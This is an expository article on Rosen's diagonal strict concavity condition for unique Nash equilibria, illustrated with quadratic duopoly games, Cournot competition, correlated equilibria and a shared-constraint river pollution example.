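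When profits are concave, firms that know demand only locally can reach the true equilibrium. *Oligopoly Games with Local Monopolistic Approximation* (Bischi, Naimzada and Sbragia, 2007) studies firms that choose outputs repeatedly. In each period, a firm assumes that demand is a straight line through the current price with the correct local slope, and it ignores its competitors' outputs. The paper finds that the firms' outputs may still converge to a Nash equilibrium of the game with full information. In the linear duopoly, the approximation is exact. If the firms produce 3 and 5, the price is 6, and the smaller firm infers that it could sell an output of q at a price of 9 − q. With a unit cost of 2, its best choice is 3.5, which is also its true best response to 5.

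## A two-player quadratic game and Rosen's condition for a unique equilibrium

The linear duopoly has strictly concave profits and exactly one equilibrium, but the first fact does not imply the second. A small game with two adjustable numbers shows what else is needed. Player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both between −1 and 1, and their payoffs are

u₁ = −x²/2 + bxy and u₂ = −y²/2 + cxy.

The number b sets how strongly player 2's choice affects player 1, and c sets how strongly player 1's choice affects player 2. Player 1 wants to be on the same side of zero as player 2 if b is positive, and on the opposite side if b is negative.

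### Unique best responses, three equilibria

The slope of player 1's payoff in x is by − x, and the second derivative is −1. The payoff is strictly concave in x for every b, so player 1 has exactly one best response to each y. That response is x = by, or the nearest end of the interval if by lies outside it. Player 2's best response is y = cx, with the same adjustment.

Let b = c = 2, so that each player wants to choose twice the other's number. At (0, 0) neither wants to move. At (1, 1) each would like to choose 2, but the interval stops at 1, so this is also an equilibrium, and so is (−1, −1) by the same reasoning. There are no others, because if both players are strictly inside the interval, then x = 2y and y = 2x, which only (0, 0) satisfies, and if one player is at an end, the other's best response is the same end. Each player gets 1.5 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and 0 at (0, 0).

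Without the interval's bounds, the outer equilibria would disappear and only (0, 0) would remain. But a game can also have multiple equilibria when strategies are unbounded. *Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium in Continuous Weighted Potential Games* (Caruso, Ceparano and Morgan, 2017) gives an example in which the two players choose any real numbers x and y and receive payoffs −exp(x²) + 3xy and −y²/2 + 3xy, respectively. Each player's payoff is strictly concave in that player's own strategy, yet the game has equilibria at (0, 0) and at roughly (1.23, 3.68) and (−1.23, −3.68).

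Concavity in a player's own strategy restricts only how that player's payoff changes when they move alone. In the quadratic game, both players must move to get from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope of player 1's payoff in x rises from 0 to 1 between these profiles, because the increase in x lowers it by 1 while the increase in y raises it by 2. Each player's incentive to keep moving in the same direction therefore grows as they move together.

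### Diagonal strict concavity

Rosen's condition rules out this kind of joint reinforcement. Give each player i a positive weight rᵢ and stack the players' weighted gradients into one vector, the pseudogradient:

g(s) = (r₁∇₁u₁(s), …, rₙ∇ₙuₙ(s)).

Here ∇ᵢuᵢ is the gradient of player i's payoff in player i's own strategy. In the quadratic game the pseudogradient is

g(x, y) = (r₁(by − x), r₂(cx − y)).

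A game is diagonally strictly concave if, for some choice of positive weights,

(s′ − s)·(g(s′) − g(s)) < 0 for every two different profiles s and s′.

The weights must be the same for all pairs of profiles. For a single player who chooses one number, the condition means that the slope of the payoff falls as the number rises. With several players, some slopes may rise as the profile moves, as long as the weighted sum on the left is still negative.

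The sign of the inequality in Rosen's condition varies between papers. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising diagonal strict concavity property for uniqueness of Nash equilibrium*, note that the inequality reverses when players minimise costs instead of maximising payoffs, and the property is then called diagonal strict convexity. Ui (2008), in *Correlated equilibrium and concave games*, keeps the payoffs but puts a minus sign in front of the gradients, which gives the condition known in the theory of variational inequalities as strict monotonicity.

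Multiplying a player's payoff by a positive number changes neither that player's best responses nor the equilibria, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing units for each player's payoff. Rosen's condition requires only that some choice of units works.

If the inner product is never positive but may be zero, the game is monotone, as in the quadratic game with b = c = 1. With equal weights of 1, a change of p in x and q in y gives an inner product of −(p − q)², which is zero when both players move by the same amount. Every profile (a, a) is an equilibrium of this game, as in the game of the two friends who wanted to meet.

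### The uniqueness theorem

Suppose each player has a non-empty, convex and compact strategy set that does not depend on the other players' choices, and payoffs are continuously differentiable. By Rosen's theorem, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium if it is diagonally strictly concave.

To prove that there cannot be two, suppose that s and s′ are different equilibria. Since sᵢ is a best response at s, player i's payoff there has no positive slope in the direction of s′ᵢ. Likewise, it has no positive slope at s′ in the direction of sᵢ:

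∇ᵢuᵢ(s)·(s′ᵢ − sᵢ) ≤ 0,

∇ᵢuᵢ(s′)·(sᵢ − s′ᵢ) ≤ 0.

Add these two inequalities and reverse the sign:

(∇ᵢuᵢ(s′) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(s))·(s′ᵢ − sᵢ) ≥ 0.

Now multiply by rᵢ and add over all players. The result is

(s′ − s)·(g(s′) − g(s)) ≥ 0,

which contradicts diagonal strict concavity. So the two equilibria must be the same.

The game with b = c = 2, which has three equilibria, illustrates the proof. The players' slopes are (0, 0) at the profile (0, 0) and (1, 1) at the profile (1, 1). Between these profiles, the inner product of the change in strategies and the change in weighted slopes is r₁ + r₂. This is positive for any weights, so no weights satisfy the condition.

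This half of the proof does not use compactness, so, as Altman and colleagues point out, it also works for unbounded strategy sets if an equilibrium exists. Existence follows from the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem once we know that each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy.

That concavity does not have to be assumed separately. Take two profiles that differ only in player i's strategy. All the other terms of the inner product vanish, and what remains is

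rᵢ(∇ᵢuᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − ∇ᵢuᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ))·(s′ᵢ − sᵢ) < 0.

The slope of player i's payoff therefore strictly decreases along any line in that player's strategy set, so the payoff is strictly concave in the player's own strategy. The converse is false, since in the game with b = c = 2 each player's payoff is strictly concave in their own strategy but no weights satisfy Rosen's condition.

Rosen (1965) states in the abstract of *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* that there is "a unique equilibrium point for every strictly concave game". By "strictly concave" he meant diagonal strict concavity, which is stronger than strict concavity of each payoff in the player's own strategy. The quadratic game shows that the weaker property does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Rosen also allowed constraints that link the players' strategies, which require a narrower notion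 of equilibrium.

### The matrix test

Checking every pair of profiles is impractical, but if payoffs are twice continuously differentiable, it is enough to check a condition at each profile. Let G(s) be the Jacobian of the pseudogradient (the matrix of its partial derivatives) and G(s)ᵀ its transpose. The game is diagonally strictly concave if G(s) + G(s)ᵀ is negative definite at every profile s, which means that v·(G(s) + G(s)ᵀ)v < 0 for every non-zero vector v.

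To see why, let d = s′ − s and h(t) = d·g(s + td) for t between 0 and 1. The derivative of h is d·Gd, which equals half of d·(G + Gᵀ)d and is therefore negative. So h(1) is less than h(0), which is Rosen's inequality. The test is sufficient but not necessary. For example, a single player with payoff −x⁴ satisfies the condition, because the slope −4x³ always falls as x increases, but fails the test at x = 0, where the second derivative is zero.

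For the quadratic game the matrix G + Gᵀ is

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| x | −2r₁ | r₁b + r₂c |
| y | r₁b + r₂c | −2r₂ |

It is the same at every profile. The diagonal entries are negative, so the matrix is negative definite exactly when its determinant is positive:

(r₁b + r₂c)² < 4r₁r₂.

Positive weights that satisfy this exist exactly when bc < 1. Suppose that bc ≥ 1. The square of a sum of two numbers is at least four times their product, so (r₁b + r₂c)² ≥ 4r₁r₂bc ≥ 4r₁r₂, and no weights work. Suppose instead that bc < 1 and that b and c are both nonzero. Take r₁ = |c| and r₂ = |b|. If b and c have opposite signs, the two terms on the left cancel. If they have the same sign, the left side is 4(bc)² and the right side is 4bc, which is larger. If c = 0, the inequality becomes r₁b² < 4r₂, which holds for any small enough r₁, and the case b = 0 is similar.

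With b = 3 and c = 0.2, player 1 reacts strongly to player 2, but player 2 hardly reacts to player 1. With equal weights of 1, the left side is 3.2² = 10.24 and the right side is 4, so the test fails. The condition itself also fails, because between (0, 0) and (1, 1) player 1's slope rises by 2 and player 2's falls by 0.8, and the sum of these changes is positive. With weights (0.2, 3), the left side is 1.44 and the right side is 2.4, so the test succeeds. Between the same two profiles, the weighted changes are 0.4 and −2.4, and their sum is negative. The equilibrium at (0, 0) is therefore unique, which the test with equal weights could not show.

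In this game, the equilibrium also stops being unique at bc = 1, where the best-response lines coincide and all their points in the square are equilibria. When bc > 1, there are three equilibria, one at the centre and two with at least one player at an end of the interval. But Rosen's condition is not necessary for uniqueness in general. Altman and colleagues describe a bidding game that has a unique equilibrium even though the matrix test fails for all weights.

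Economists often show that a game passes the test by checking a simpler property. In a pricing game with linear demand, *Decentralized Multi-product Pricing* (2026) assumes that cross-price effects are limited relative to each product's own-price effect, in both the rows and the columns of the demand matrix. This property, called two-sided diagonal dominance, makes the symmetric matrix negative definite with equal weights. In the quadratic game, the corresponding requirement is |b| + |c| < 2, which is stricter than bc < 1.

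Another sufficient condition is that each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own strategy, with a negative definite second-derivative matrix, and convex in the others' strategies taken together, and that the sum of all payoffs is concave in the whole profile. G + Gᵀ is then a sum of matrices that are each negative definite or negative semidefinite. *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) uses a decomposition of this type to show that Rosen's theorem covers a class of games. The condition on the sum cannot be dropped. In the quadratic game, each player's payoff is linear, and therefore convex, in the other's strategy for any b and c. But when b = c = 2, the sum of the payoffs is −x²/2 − y²/2 + 4xy, which is not concave, and the game has three equilibria.

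### A unique equilibrium that best responses miss

A unique equilibrium is a more useful prediction if players who start elsewhere tend to reach it. Whether they do depends on how they adjust their strategies. One possibility is gradient adjustment, in which each player continuously changes strategy in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest. Another is for each player to jump straight to a best response.

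Rosen reports in his abstract that a gradient-type adjustment always reaches the equilibrium of a diagonally strictly concave game. According to the encyclopedia article *Concave game*, each player in Rosen's model moves at a rate equal to their weight, and the convergence theorems assume that the matrix test holds.

For separate strategy sets, a short argument covers any positive speeds. Suppose that player i moves along the gradient at speed kᵢ, sliding along the edge of the strategy set where necessary, and let s* be the equilibrium. Measure the distance to it by

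V = ½ Σᵢ (rᵢ/kᵢ)‖sᵢ − s*ᵢ‖².

The edges of the strategy sets can only help to reduce V, so its rate of change is at most (s − s*)·g(s). This equals

(s − s*)·(g(s) − g(s*)) + (s − s*)·g(s*).

The first term is negative by Rosen's condition, and the second is never positive because s* satisfies the first-order condition. So V falls until the players reach s*.

Without the weights, the distance from the equilibrium can increase at first. Suppose b = 3 and c = 0.2, and both players start at 0.2 and adjust at the same speed. Player 1's slope is 0.4 and player 2's is −0.16, so the ordinary distance initially grows. The weighted distance, which counts player 2's position fifteen times as much as player 1's, decreases from the start.

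Now let b = 2 and c = −2. Each player wants to be twice as far from zero as the other, player 1 on the same side and player 2 on the opposite side. Rosen's condition holds because bc = −4, and equal weights satisfy it because the two interaction terms cancel. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). Under gradient adjustment at equal speeds, the players spiral inwards and their distance from (0, 0) shrinks in proportion to e⁻ᵗ.

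If both players instead jump to their best responses at the same time, they move away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). From (0.1, 0) they go to (0, −0.2), then (−0.4, 0), (0, 0.8) and (1, 0). From then on they cycle through (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). They also cycle if they take turns. If x = 1, player 2 chooses −1, player 1 follows to −1, player 2 switches to 1, and player 1 returns to 1.

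The difference lies in the size of the steps. In this game, a best response is the same as a gradient step of size 1, because x + (by − x) = by. If both players take steps of size h and stay inside the square, the squared distance from (0, 0) is multiplied by

(1 − h)² + 4h².

This factor is below 1 only if h < 0.4. With h = 0.2, each step shrinks the distance by about 11 per cent, while a full best response doubles it.

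In *The Game of Marginal Utilities*, Sonin, Gaitsgori and Malinovsky (2026) find the same contrast in a richer game. Players divide fixed resources among projects, and a player who puts xᵢ into project i receives aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + Xᵢ) from it, where Xᵢ is the total that all players put in. They prove that the game satisfies Rosen's condition with equal weights and has a unique equilibrium.

One example has two projects, with a = (9, 4) and b = (2, 1), and two players, with resources of 70 and 1. In equilibrium the large player puts about 48.4 into the first project and the small player puts in about 0.76. But suppose the players take turns choosing best responses, and the small player starts with everything in the second project. The large player then puts 42.4 into the first. The small player moves everything to the first project, the large player raises its investment there to about 50.4, and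 the small player moves everything back. In numerical experiments, every starting point other than the equilibrium led to this cycle.

Sonin and colleagues also prove that gradient steps converge from every starting point if the step size is below 2μ/K². Here μ and K are constants such that, for any two profiles, the inner product in Rosen's condition is at most −μ times the squared distance between them, and the pseudogradient changes by at most K times the distance. In the quadratic game with b = 2 and c = −2, μ is 1 and K² is 5, so the bound is 0.4, the same limit as in the direct calculation.

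### Cournot competition with more than two firms

Economists met this problem first in Cournot's model. Extend the linear duopoly to n firms with a total output of Q, and leave aside the floor on the price. The slope of firm i's profit is 12 − Q − qᵢ. If the outputs change by amounts dᵢ that add up to D, the inner product in Rosen's condition with equal weights is

−Σᵢ dᵢ² − D².

This is negative unless nothing changes. So for any number of firms there is a unique equilibrium, in which each produces 12/(n + 1).

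Suppose that in each period every firm chooses its best response to the previous period's outputs. Firm i's new output is (12 − Q + qᵢ)/2. Differences between firms halve in every period. Adding over the firms shows that the gap between total output and its equilibrium value is multiplied by

−(n − 1)/2.

With two firms the factor is −1/2, so outputs converge to the equilibrium. With three it is −1, and if all three firms start at 4 instead of the equilibrium output of 3, they alternate between 2 and 4 forever. With four it is −1.5, and outputs move away from equilibrium. Four firms that start at 3, when their equilibrium output is 2.4, go on to produce 1.5, then 3.75, 0.375 and about 5.44 each. The best-response formula then gives a negative output, so they all produce nothing. After that they alternate between 6, the output of a monopolist, and nothing.

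This result is named after Theocharis, who published it in 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, trace the argument back to Palander, who gave a more general version in a Swedish article of 1939. Palander and Theocharis studied only the linear equations, which allow negative outputs. Cánovas and colleagues require outputs to be nonnegative. They prove that with five or more firms of equal cost, the industry ends in the cycle between zero and monopoly output unless total output starts at its equilibrium value, in which case the firms converge to the equilibrium.

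*Price Increase and Stability with New Entries in Cournot Markets* (Villanova, Paradís and colleagues, 2012) describes how McManus and Quandt responded to Theocharis in 1961. They replaced the jumps with continuous adjustment, in which each firm changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between its best response and its current output. The equilibrium is then stable for any number of firms and any positive speeds. Rosen's argument explains why, because the slope of a firm's profit in this model is exactly twice that gap, which makes continuous partial adjustment the same as gradient adjustment.

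Fisher reached the same conclusion in 1961 but commented that the tendency to instability still rises with the number of sellers. Villanova and colleagues found this remark puzzling, but it has a clear meaning if firms adjust in discrete periods and each closes only a fraction α of the gap to its best response each time. The deviation of total output from equilibrium is then multiplied by 1 − α(n + 1)/2 each period, so the process converges only if α is less than 4/(n + 1). With four firms, each must close less than 80 per cent of the gap, and with ten, less than about 36 per cent. The equilibrium remains unique however many firms there are.

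### Two other routes to uniqueness

Another way to prove uniqueness, besides Rosen's theorem, uses the players' best-response functions. Composing them gives a function that takes each strategy x of player 1 to player 1's best response to player 2's best response to x. If this function always brings two strategies closer together by at least a fixed proportion, it is a contraction. By Banach's fixed point theorem it then has exactly one fixed point, which is player 1's strategy in the game's only equilibrium. Caruso and colleagues present this as the standard uniqueness argument.

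In the quadratic game, the composed function has slope bc away from the ends of the interval, so it is a contraction when |bc| < 1. The contraction argument also proves that repeated best responses converge. It does not cover b = 2 and c = −2, where the equilibrium is unique but repeated best responses do not converge.

The contraction method can in turn succeed where Rosen's condition fails, because it does not require concavity. Suppose player 2 gets −(y − x/2)² and player 1 gets 1/(1 + (x − y/2)²). Each player's best response is half the other's strategy, so the composed function has slope 1/4 and (0, 0) is the only equilibrium. Player 1's payoff has a single peak but is not concave in x far from the peak, for example at x = 1 and y = −1. Diagonal strict concavity requires strict concavity in x, so it fails for every choice of weights.

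The other method is to find a potential, a single function P of the whole profile. In a potential game, whenever one player alone changes strategy, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In a weighted potential game, the two changes are proportional, with a fixed positive factor for each player. Ui proves that a smooth potential is strictly concave exactly when the game is diagonally strictly concave with equal weights. The equivalence holds because, with equal weights, the pseudogradient is the gradient of P, and a smooth function is strictly concave exactly when its gradient satisfies the inequality. A smooth, strictly concave potential is therefore a special case of Rosen's condition.

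The quadratic game with b = c has the potential

P = −x²/2 − y²/2 + bxy.

For b = 2, this function is strictly concave in x and in y separately, but along the diagonal x = y it equals x², which is convex. Its maxima on the square are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The third equilibrium, (0, 0), is a saddle point, where neither player can gain by moving alone but both can gain by moving together. If b and c differ but have the same sign, the game has a weighted potential, which is strictly concave when bc < 1. If they have opposite signs, there is no potential, because any P that matched one player's interests would conflict with the other's.

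| b, c | bc | Equilibria | Are best responses a contraction? | Is there a strictly concave weighted potential? | Does Rosen's condition hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | (0, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with equal weights |
| 3, 0.2 | 0.6 | (0, 0) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with weights (0.2, 3) |
| 2, −2 | −4 | (0, 0) | No | No, there is no potential | Yes, with equal weights |
| 1, 1 | 1 | Every (a, a) | No | No | No |
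| 2, 2 | 4 | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | No | No | No |

Caruso and colleagues also study the case in which best responses always move strategies farther apart. On the whole real line, the game with b = c = 2 has only the equilibrium (0, 0), even though its potential is not concave and has no maximum. Their theorem generalises this to weighted potential games in which the composed best-response function has a slope that is bounded and always above 1 by a fixed margin. The proof uses the inverse of this function, which is a contraction. The theorem needs unbounded strategy sets. On the square, the ends of the interval stop the expansion and create two more equilibria.

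If a potential P is smooth and strictly concave on a product of closed intervals, players who best-respond in turn converge to the equilibrium, because each move raises P and the equilibrium is its maximum. Rosen's condition alone does not guarantee this. Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018), in *Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games*, use Cournot competition with linear demand as an example of a potential game. With the numbers above, its potential is strictly concave, so four firms that start at 3 and adjust one after another approach 2.4. After the first round they produce 1.5, 2.25, 2.625 and about 2.81, and after the second their outputs all lie between 2.15 and 2.62. Theocharis's instability arises because the firms respond simultaneously, each unaware that the others are about to make the same correction.

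### Correlated equilibria

The uniqueness theorem leaves open whether players could coordinate on something other than a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a probability distribution that all players know, and privately tells each player only their own strategy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the mediator's recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium, pure or mixed, is a correlated equilibrium, but there may be many others. In the quadratic game with b = c = 2, the mediator can toss a coin to choose between (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A player told to play 1 knows the other was told the same, and has no reason to choose anything else.

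Ui proves that if a game with compact strategy sets satisfies Rosen's condition (diagonal strict concavity), its only correlated equilibrium puts probability one on the unique Nash equilibrium.

The proof resembles Rosen's. Let s* be the Nash equilibrium. Combining the first-order condition at s* with diagonal strict concavity gives, for every other profile s,

Σᵢ rᵢ∇ᵢuᵢ(s)·(s*ᵢ − sᵢ) > 0.

In words, at any profile other than s*, the weighted sum of the slopes of the players' payoffs towards their own equilibrium strategies is positive. If a distribution gives some probability to such profiles, the expected value of this sum is positive, so at least one player's term has a positive expected value. That player can gain by moving a small fraction of the way from each recommendation towards s*ᵢ, so the distribution is not a correlated equilibrium.

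Earlier results covered narrower classes of games. Liu showed in 1996 that Cournot competition with linear demand has a unique correlated equilibrium, and Neyman's *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) extended this to all games with compact strategy sets and a smooth, strictly concave potential. Ui's theorem does not require a potential, so it also covers the quadratic game with b = 2 and c = −2.

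Ui's condition is weaker than Rosen's because it lets each player's weight vary with that player's own strategy. This permits some payoffs that are not concave. For example, in a game with one player whose payoff is 1/(1 + x²), the payoff's slope is −2x/(1 + x²)², which does not always fall as x rises. Multiplying the slope by the variable weight (1 + x²)² gives −2x, which always falls.

### How hard the condition is to check

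For quadratic payoffs, the matrix G is constant, so one calculation is enough to check whether given weights satisfy Rosen's condition. For more complicated payoffs, G changes with the strategy profile, and the condition has to hold at every profile. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, show that checking this can be extremely difficult even when the payoffs are polynomials.

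Suppose a game's strategy sets are compact, convex and defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. If some player's payoff has degree three or more in that player's own strategy, deciding whether the game is concave is strongly NP-hard, and so is deciding whether it is monotone. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide either question in polynomial time for all such games, even if the coefficients are small whole numbers. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether even a single cubic polynomial in many variables is convex on a box. The difficulty arises in games with many strategic variables. If a player chooses one number and has a cubic payoff, the second derivative is linear in that number, so concavity is easy to check when the others' strategies are fixed.

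Leon and colleagues also offer a way to certify most cases. A game with polynomial payoffs is monotone if the expression −v·(G + Gᵀ)v is never negative for any profile and any vector v of length one. This expression is itself a polynomial, and one way to prove that a polynomial is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. In the quadratic game with b = 3, c = 0.2 and weights (0.2, 3), half of the expression is

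0.2v₁² − 1.2v₁v₂ + 3v₂² = 0.2(v₁ − 3v₂)² + 1.2v₂².

The right-hand side is positive unless both v₁ and v₂ are zero, so Rosen's condition holds. When the expression also depends on the strategy profile, the certificate can use the inequalities that define the strategy sets, multiplied by further sums of squares.

A computer can search for squares up to a given degree by semidefinite programming, an efficiently solvable type of convex optimisation. Raising the permitted degree gives a hierarchy of increasingly strong tests. Under a mild technical assumption on the strategy sets, every game whose matrix is negative definite throughout passes at some level, and so does almost every monotone game. The same holds for concave games, with the second derivatives of each player's payoff in that player's own strategy replacing the full matrix. Failing at one level doesn't show that a game is not monotone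 or concave, because it may pass at the next. The semidefinite programs also get larger at each level.

Leon and colleagues define monotone games with equal weights. The game with b = 3 and c = 0.2 is not monotone under this definition, so no level of their hierarchy would certify it as it stands. Proving uniqueness with their method may first require rescaling the players' payoffs, here by 0.2 and 3.

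## Dividing a shared resource: unique equilibria under a common constraint

Rosen's uniqueness theorem assumes that each player's options stay the same whatever the others do. This fails when players share a limited resource, such as a river's capacity to carry waste or a cable's capacity to carry data, because what one player uses is unavailable to the rest. Under a shared limit, a game can satisfy diagonal strict concavity and still have infinitely many equilibria. Rosen fixed in advance how the players share the burden of the limit, which leaves only one equilibrium.

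### One unit for two players

Two players take nonnegative amounts x and y of a good. Each would like 1 unit, and their payoffs are −(x − 1)²/2 and −(y − 1)²/2. Together they may take at most 1 unit, so x + y ≤ 1.

Neither payoff depends on the other player's choice, and each is strictly concave. The pseudogradient is (r₁(1 − x), r₂(1 − y)). If x changes by p and y by q, the inner product of (p, q) with the resulting change in the pseudogradient is −r₁p² − r₂q². This is negative unless p and q are both zero, so diagonal strict concavity holds for all positive weights r₁ and r₂. Without the limit, the only equilibrium would be for each player to take 1.

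With the limit, each player can choose only from what the other leaves. A profile that satisfies the constraint is a generalized Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy while still satisfying the constraint. If player 2 takes 0.7, player 1 does best to take the remaining 0.3, and player 2 then does best to keep 0.7. Every division that uses the whole unit is an equilibrium for the same reason. If the players leave some of it, either player gains by taking more. Altman and colleagues find the same set of equilibria for any number of players who divide a research grant or time on a communication channel.

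One step of the earlier uniqueness proof fails under a shared limit, because a player may be unable to move in a direction that would raise their payoff. For example, (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4) are both equilibria. At the first, player 1's payoff has a slope of 0.7 in the direction of 0.6. Without the shared limit, player 1 would gain by moving toward 0.6, but player 2 already holds the rest of the resource.

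### Shadow prices and normalized equilibrium

Suppose player 1 faced a price λ₁ per unit instead of a limit. Player 1 would then choose x so that 1 − x = λ₁, which gives x = 0.3 at a price of 0.7. This price is player 1's Lagrange multiplier, or shadow price, for the limit. It is the rate at which player 1's payoff would rise if the limit were slightly looser for player 1. At (0.3, 0.7), player 2's shadow price is 0.3, which is lower because player 2 is closer to having enough.

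In general, write the constraint as h(s) ≥ 0, where h is a concave function of the whole profile. At an equilibrium s*, each player i has a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 with

∇ᵢuᵢ(s*) + λᵢ∇ᵢh(s*) = 0 and λᵢh(s*) = 0.

The second equation says that a limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. (Several constraints have one multiplier each, and the argument is the same.) Nothing so far relates one player's multiplier to another's. Rosen called an equilibrium normalized if, for some positive weights rᵢ and a single number λ ≥ 0,

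λᵢ = λ/rᵢ for every player i.

With equal weights, the two players have the same shadow price, so 1 − x = 1 − y and each takes half. With weights 2 and 1, player 1's shadow price is half of player 2's, so 1 − x = (1 − y)/2. Since y = 1 − x, this gives x = 2/3 and y = 1/3, with shadow prices of 1/3 and 2/3. For any weights, player 1's share is r₁/(r₁ + r₂), so only the ratio of the weights matters.

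Every division except (1, 0) and (0, 1) is normalized for some weights. At those two, one player has everything they want and a shadow price of zero, while the other player's shadow price is positive. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) notes more generally that with one shared constraint, every equilibrium at which all the players' multipliers are positive is normalized for some weights.

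### Why fixed weights give one equilibrium

Suppose the set X of feasible profiles is non-empty, convex and compact, payoffs are continuous, and each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy. Rosen proved that a normalized equilibrium then exists for every choice of positive weights. If, in addition, the payoffs and constraints are differentiable, multipliers exist for the constraints, and the game is diagonally strictly concave for the chosen weights, there is only one normalized equilibrium for those weights.

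To see why the earlier proof works again, multiply each player's first-order condition by rᵢ. Since rᵢλᵢ = λ, the conditions stack into

g(s*) + λ∇h(s*) = 0.

Take any other feasible profile s. Since h is concave, h(s) ≤ h(s*) + ∇h(s*)·(s − s*). Multiply by λ. The left side is at least zero and λh(s*) is zero, so λ∇h(s*)·(s − s*) ≥ 0, and therefore

g(s*)·(s − s*) ≤ 0 for every s in X.

This condition covers joint moves by several players, whereas an ordinary generalized equilibrium rules out only gains from moving alone. At (0.3, 0.7) with equal weights, g is (0.7, 0.3). A joint move to (0.6, 0.4) gives 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is positive, so the equilibrium at (0.3, 0.7) is not normalized for equal weights. Two normalized equilibria for the same weights would each satisfy the condition in the direction of the other, and adding the two inequalities would contradict diagonal strict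 concavity as before.

Existence needs a different map from the usual one, because simultaneous best responses may break the constraint. If both players start with nothing, each one's best response is to take the whole unit. Rosen instead assigned to each profile x the profiles y in X that maximise

Σᵢ rᵢuᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

Each term is the payoff of a player who switches alone, but the switches must be feasible together. The sum is concave in y, so its maximisers form a convex set and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point. Calderón and Cotrina reach the same result through an ordinary two-player game, in which one player chooses x in X to be as close as possible to y and the other chooses y in X to maximise the sum. By the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem, this game has an equilibrium, and x equals y there.

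### Three polluters on a river

Krawczyk and Uryasev (2000), in *Relaxation algorithms to find Nash equilibria with economic applications*, applied these ideas to three firms that sell the same product and discharge waste into one river. Firm j produces xⱼ and earns

[3 − 0.01(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)]xⱼ − (c₁ⱼ + c₂ⱼxⱼ)xⱼ.

The waste decays on its way to two monitoring stations, and the authority allows at most 100 units at each. *Numerical solutions to coupled-constraint (or generalised Nash) equilibrium problems* (Krawczyk, 2006) gives the constants. The last two columns below, one for each station, show each firm's emissions per unit of output multiplied by a coefficient for decay and transport between that firm and the station.

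| Firm | c₁ⱼ | c₂ⱼ | Pollution at station 1 per unit of output | Pollution at station 2 per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 3.25 | 2.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 4.125 | 2.81 |

This is Cournot competition with linear demand, so equal weights satisfy Rosen's condition. The algorithm finds the equilibrium by repeatedly moving from the current outputs x part of the way towards the feasible profile y that maximises the sum in Rosen's existence proof. In *Relaxation Algorithms in Finding Nash Equilibria*, Berridge and Krawczyk started from zero output and moved halfway to y at each step. After one step, the outputs were 9.68, 8.59 and 1.90, and after twenty they had settled at about 21.14, 16.03 and 2.73.

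Pollution at station 1 is then 100, and each firm's shadow price for that limit is 0.5744. For example, one more unit of output would earn firm 1 about 1.87 and add 3.25 units of pollution there, which is about 0.57 per unit of pollution. Pollution at station 2 is only 81.17, below the limit, so the shadow price there is zero.

Without limits, the firms would produce 55.35, 14.91 and 53.68, and pollution at station 1 would be about 420. The limit cuts firm 3's profit from 57.64 to 6.61. Firm 2, which pollutes least per unit, produces slightly more and doubles its profit from 13.35 to 26.92, because its rivals produce less, which raises the price.

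*Solving equilibrium problems using extended mathematical programming* (2018) reports a very different generalized equilibrium of this game under the same limits, with outputs of 0, 6.47 and 22.28. Firm 3, the heaviest polluter per unit, uses most of the allowance, and firm 1 can't produce anything because station 1 is already at its limit. The shadow prices are about 1.50 for firm 2 and 0.46 for firm 3, and at least 0.80 for firm 1.

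### Charging the shadow price

A regulator can bring about the normalized equilibrium by charging each firm 0.5744 for every unit of pollution it causes at station 1. This comes to about 1.87 per unit of output for firm 1, 0.72 for firm 2 and 2.37 for firm 3. Each firm may then choose any output, so the strategies are no longer coupled. Because the charge is linear, Rosen's condition still holds, and the firms' first-order conditions are those of the normalized equilibrium, so it is the only equilibrium under the charge. The firms pay about 57 in total, which the regulator could return in fixed sums without affecting their choices.

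Krawczyk proposes a penalty that nobody pays in equilibrium. Every firm owes 0.5744 for each unit by which total pollution at station 1 exceeds 100. The regulator only has to read the station, not trace pollution to its source. The resulting game has more than one equilibrium, although Krawczyk says its solution is unique. Outputs of 20.4, 21.02 and 1.8 also bring station 1 to exactly 100, and the firms' shadow prices there are about 0.571, 0.108 and 0.573. No firm gains by exceeding the limit, because all three prices are below the penalty rate, or by producing less, because all three are positive.

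A penalty that is too high enforces the limit but restores the multiple equilibria of the original game. When two players divide one unit and the penalty rate on the excess is 0.5, the equal division is the only equilibrium. At a rate of 0.6, every division that gives each player between 0.4 and 0.6 is an equilibrium, and at 1 or more, every full division is.

### Where do the weights come from?

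In a game without shared constraints, the weights matter only for the proof, because the equilibrium is the same whichever weights satisfy Rosen's condition. Under a shared constraint, different weights select different equilibria, and the players' payoffs and options don't determine which weights to use, so uniqueness depends on a choice made outside the game. *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* makes this choice explicitly, by looking for weights whose equilibrium meets a separate standard of fairness.

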